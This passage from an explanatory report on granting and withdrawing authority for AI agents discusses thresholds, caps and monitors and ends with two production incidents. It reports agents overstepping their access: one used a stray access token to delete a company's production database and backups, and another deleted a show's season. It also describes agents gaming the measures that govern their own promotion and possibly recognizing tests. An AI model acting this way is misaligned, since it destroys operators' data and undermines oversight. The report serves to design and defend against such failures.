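| Khan and Kumar K S | A passed gate; they specify no human sign-off | A measure crosses its limit in live use or when the operator replays old tasks |
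| Shajari | The operator's policy, which may require a person | Evidence that no longer applies, or a change in conditions |

### Slow promotion and fast demotion

All four schemes lower an agent's authority automatically. The usual reason is that a needless demotion wastes staff time, while a mistaken promotion can cause irreversible harm. A person should approve promotions because the measures can't cover everything. A manager may know, for example, that the bank is about to change its fee rules, which would make last month's results a poor guide. The manager's approval adds little if they see only the same measures or have a target for cutting review costs.

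Automatic demotion can miss a real decline or demote an agent needlessly. Suppose the harness demotes the refund agent after three failures in a block of 50 cases. If the agent's failure rate has risen to 10%, this rule will trigger a demotion in 89% of blocks. At an acceptable failure rate of 1%, it will do so in only 1.4% of blocks, but over 50 blocks there is about an even chance of at least one needless demotion. The bank also needs enough staff to take over after a demotion. If the agent handles 500 refunds a day and each approval takes three minutes, staff will have 25 hours of extra work a day.

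An agent whose results hover around a threshold could move up and down repeatedly, which would confuse reviewers. Shajari suggests a waiting period before authority can rise again. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, tested a related rule. At regular intervals they calculate a readiness score from estimates of trust *T*, stability *S* and risk *R*, each between 0 and 1:

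*g* = 0.5*T* + 0.3*S* − 0.2*R*

The score corresponds to one of six levels of authority. An agent moves up one level only after three consecutive readings at least 0.05 above the boundary. If the score drops by more than 0.10 between two readings, the agent immediately moves down to the level that corresponds to the new score.

In 100 simulated runs with a sudden failure, this rule cut authority at once, while a rule that needed three readings in both directions took two intervals longer. This rule also began restoring authority after about 11 intervals, compared with 17 for the other rule. Its disadvantage was that 55.5% of its promotions during recovery came while the trust score was still below 0.60, compared with 48.0% for the other rule. The simulated levels carried no actual permissions, so the experiment measured how quickly the rule reacts, not how much harm it prevents.

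Authority should also lapse when the evidence supporting it no longer applies. Zhang and Zhang require each grant of authority to list the changes under which it remains valid, and any other change suspends the grant before the agent's next protected action. The change may be outside the agent. For example, when a coding agent moves from testing a program to releasing it, mistakes have greater consequences even though the model, tools and permissions are the same.

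Approved actions still waiting in a queue need the same treatment. Suppose a bank approves an £8,000 payment while an agent's limit is £10,000, then cuts the limit to £1,000 before the payment goes out. Shajari gives each version of an agent's authority a number and attaches that number to every approval. If the number has changed by the time the action is due, the gateway rejects the action. In a test, the gateway stopped an outdated order before it reached the simulated broker. The check can't recall an order that an outside broker has already accepted.

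### When authority and monitoring can start together

A bank doesn't need months of shadow mode before letting an agent refund a £10 fee. For small, reversible and capped actions, it can start with live authority, complete records and full retrospective review on the same day. The largest possible loss is roughly

cap per action × maximum actions per day × days until someone stops the agent

If each refund is capped at £25, the agent can issue at most 40 a day, and nobody checks them until after a three-day weekend, the bank can lose at most £3,000. It can probably recover most of that from the customers' accounts. If the bank can bear that loss, the live refunds are a cheap way to collect evidence.

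This works only if software outside the agent's control enforces the caps, including one on the total, because many small refunds can add up to a large one. The bank must also have tested the reversal on a real account, and reversal must remain possible for longer than staff usually take to find a mistake. A clinic could let an agent offer patients earlier appointments on these terms, but not cancel existing ones, since another patient may take the slot before anyone notices. Access to confidential data doesn't qualify, however small the amount, because nobody can undo a disclosure.

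### Objections to staging

Some evidence exists only after an operator has granted authority. Shajari accepts that paper trading, in which an agent places imaginary orders, can't fully show how the agent copes with partly filled orders, a broker's failure or the effect of its own trades on prices. An operator who demanded complete evidence first would therefore never grant any authority. Monitoring first requires only that the operator can observe and stop the next step, which can be small. A trading agent might start with one liquid stock and a limit of a few hundred dollars. The missing evidence is a harder problem when an action has no small version, such as filing a report to a regulator. An operator may reasonably keep prior approval for such actions permanently.

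Delay also harms people. Malik's agents took minutes to fix faults that had taken people hours, and customers would have waited longer for each repair if an engineer had to approve it. Suppose that in a clinic, waiting for approval leaves 20 of every 1,000 patients without their medicine for a day, and that reviewers prevent three serious errors. Whether approval makes these patients safer depends on the drug, since a missed day usually matters far less for a statin than for insulin. The clinic could reduce the delay by hiring another reviewer or putting urgent requests first. It could also let the agent issue three days' worth of a drug, where that is safe, while the full request waits. If delay still does more harm than the agent's errors plausibly would, the clinic should promote the agent sooner.

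Monitoring can make an operator too confident. When Shihab and colleagues spread the same decline over 5 to 20 intervals instead of one, their rule restricted the agent in only four of the 100 runs, because it reacts only to a sharp drop. On average, the agent kept more authority than its score supported for 16 to 19 of the 20 intervals, compared with about 10 under the slower rule, which needed three readings to either raise or lower authority. For example, a score that fell from 0.70 to 0.25 in five equal steps would leave the agent three levels too high. An operator could fix this fault by also demoting an agent whose score stays below its level for several readings.

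An operator can't tell from a lack of alerts alone whether the agent is safe or the monitor is missing problems. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that an absence of recorded harm may reflect limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or chance. The best protection is to test the monitor as well as the agent, by planting both slow declines and sudden faults. An operator that can't do this shouldn't use a lack of alerts as a reason to remove an approval requirement.

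Once promotion depends on a measure, the agent or its developer can improve the score without improving the work, and this is true of all of Malik's measures. An agent can raise its success rate by handing hard cases to people, and its developer can reduce rollbacks by loosening the checks after each repair. A low correction rate can also result from careless reviewing, so Weber and Taneja recommend planting errors for reviewers to catch. Zhang and Zhang point out that test results and error counts often come from the same session that would gain authority from them, which gives the agent partial control over its own promotion.

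Shajari would therefore use sources that the agent can't alter, such as protected logs, hidden test cases and human review. Even these may not help if the agent recognizes a test, a problem that Shajari's model doesn't cover. A fixed ceiling on the agent's authority would limit the damage from an undeserved promotion, but it wouldn't reveal that one had happened. Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent can't exceed the ceiling, however it changes, provided that every protected action goes through the monitor, the monitor correctly limits what each action can do, the agent can't alter the monitor, and no agent passes on more authority than it has. They haven't tested the design in a deployment.

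Finally, review may cost more than the agent saves. Suppose a clerk takes six minutes to decide a refund, at a cost of £3, and the agent's run costs 10p. If review takes five minutes, or £2.50, the agent saves only 40p per case. If staff later review one case in ten, the average cost of review falls to 25p and the saving rises to £2.65. The early reviews are therefore partly an investment, which earns back £2.25 per case once the bank moves to sampling. A bank with 50,000 refunds a year would gain £112,500 annually from the change, but one with 500 would gain only £1,125, which might not pay for the monitoring. The smaller bank should keep the agent as a drafting tool or do without it, because the high cost of review doesn't make it any safer to run the agent unobserved.

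### Two production incidents

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database and backups in nine seconds. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when a credential didn't match. It tried to fix the problem itself instead of asking someone. VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* reports that the agent found an access token for Railway, the company's cloud provider, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume.

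An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database with one call to Railway, whose system allowed the same call to wipe the backups, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage that disrupted the company and its customers. PC Gamer's *Here we go again AI deletes entire company database and all backups* reports that the story ended happily thanks to Railway's involvement. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Crane, writes that the agent afterwards listed the safety rules it had broken. Those rules were evidently instructions to the model, and nothing enforced them when it called Railway.

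Retrospective review could not have prevented the deletion, and a person watching the screen could have stopped it only by acting within nine seconds. Prior approval would have helped only if the harness paused direct calls to Railway as well as ordinary commands, and if the reviewer read the request. The failure came at an earlier stage, because the staging environment should have been as harmless as shadow mode but had a live credential within the agent's reach. Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* describes the agent as having production-level access, although the token's location suggests that nobody had deliberately granted it.

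The staged order would therefore have prevented the deletion only if PocketOS had tested the boundary and not just read the agent's list of permissions. Searching the agent's files for credentials, or trying to delete a dummy production volume from staging, could have exposed the gap. Railway could also have required a second confirmation from a person, or kept deleted volumes for a few days.

The second incident involved a Swedish reality competition show. In October, Landymore (2026) reported in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that an agent had deleted the final cut of the whole upcoming season. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, the agent was working unsupervised with access to the production server, and the show couldn't air because months of work had been lost. This suggests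 the producers had no usable backup at the time.

Here someone had apparently given the agent the access it misused, so the staged order applies more directly. An unsupervised agent on a production server has no more oversight than an agent under sampled review, and by that stage the operator should already have caps, rollback and automatic checks. If these had worked, a cap on deletions would have stopped the agent after a few files, or the editors could have rolled back the deletions. Read-only access to the finished episodes would have been simpler still, unless the agent's task required changing them. The refund agent's rule for starting early doesn't fit this case, because losing a season's final cut is a large loss and can't be reversed without a backup.
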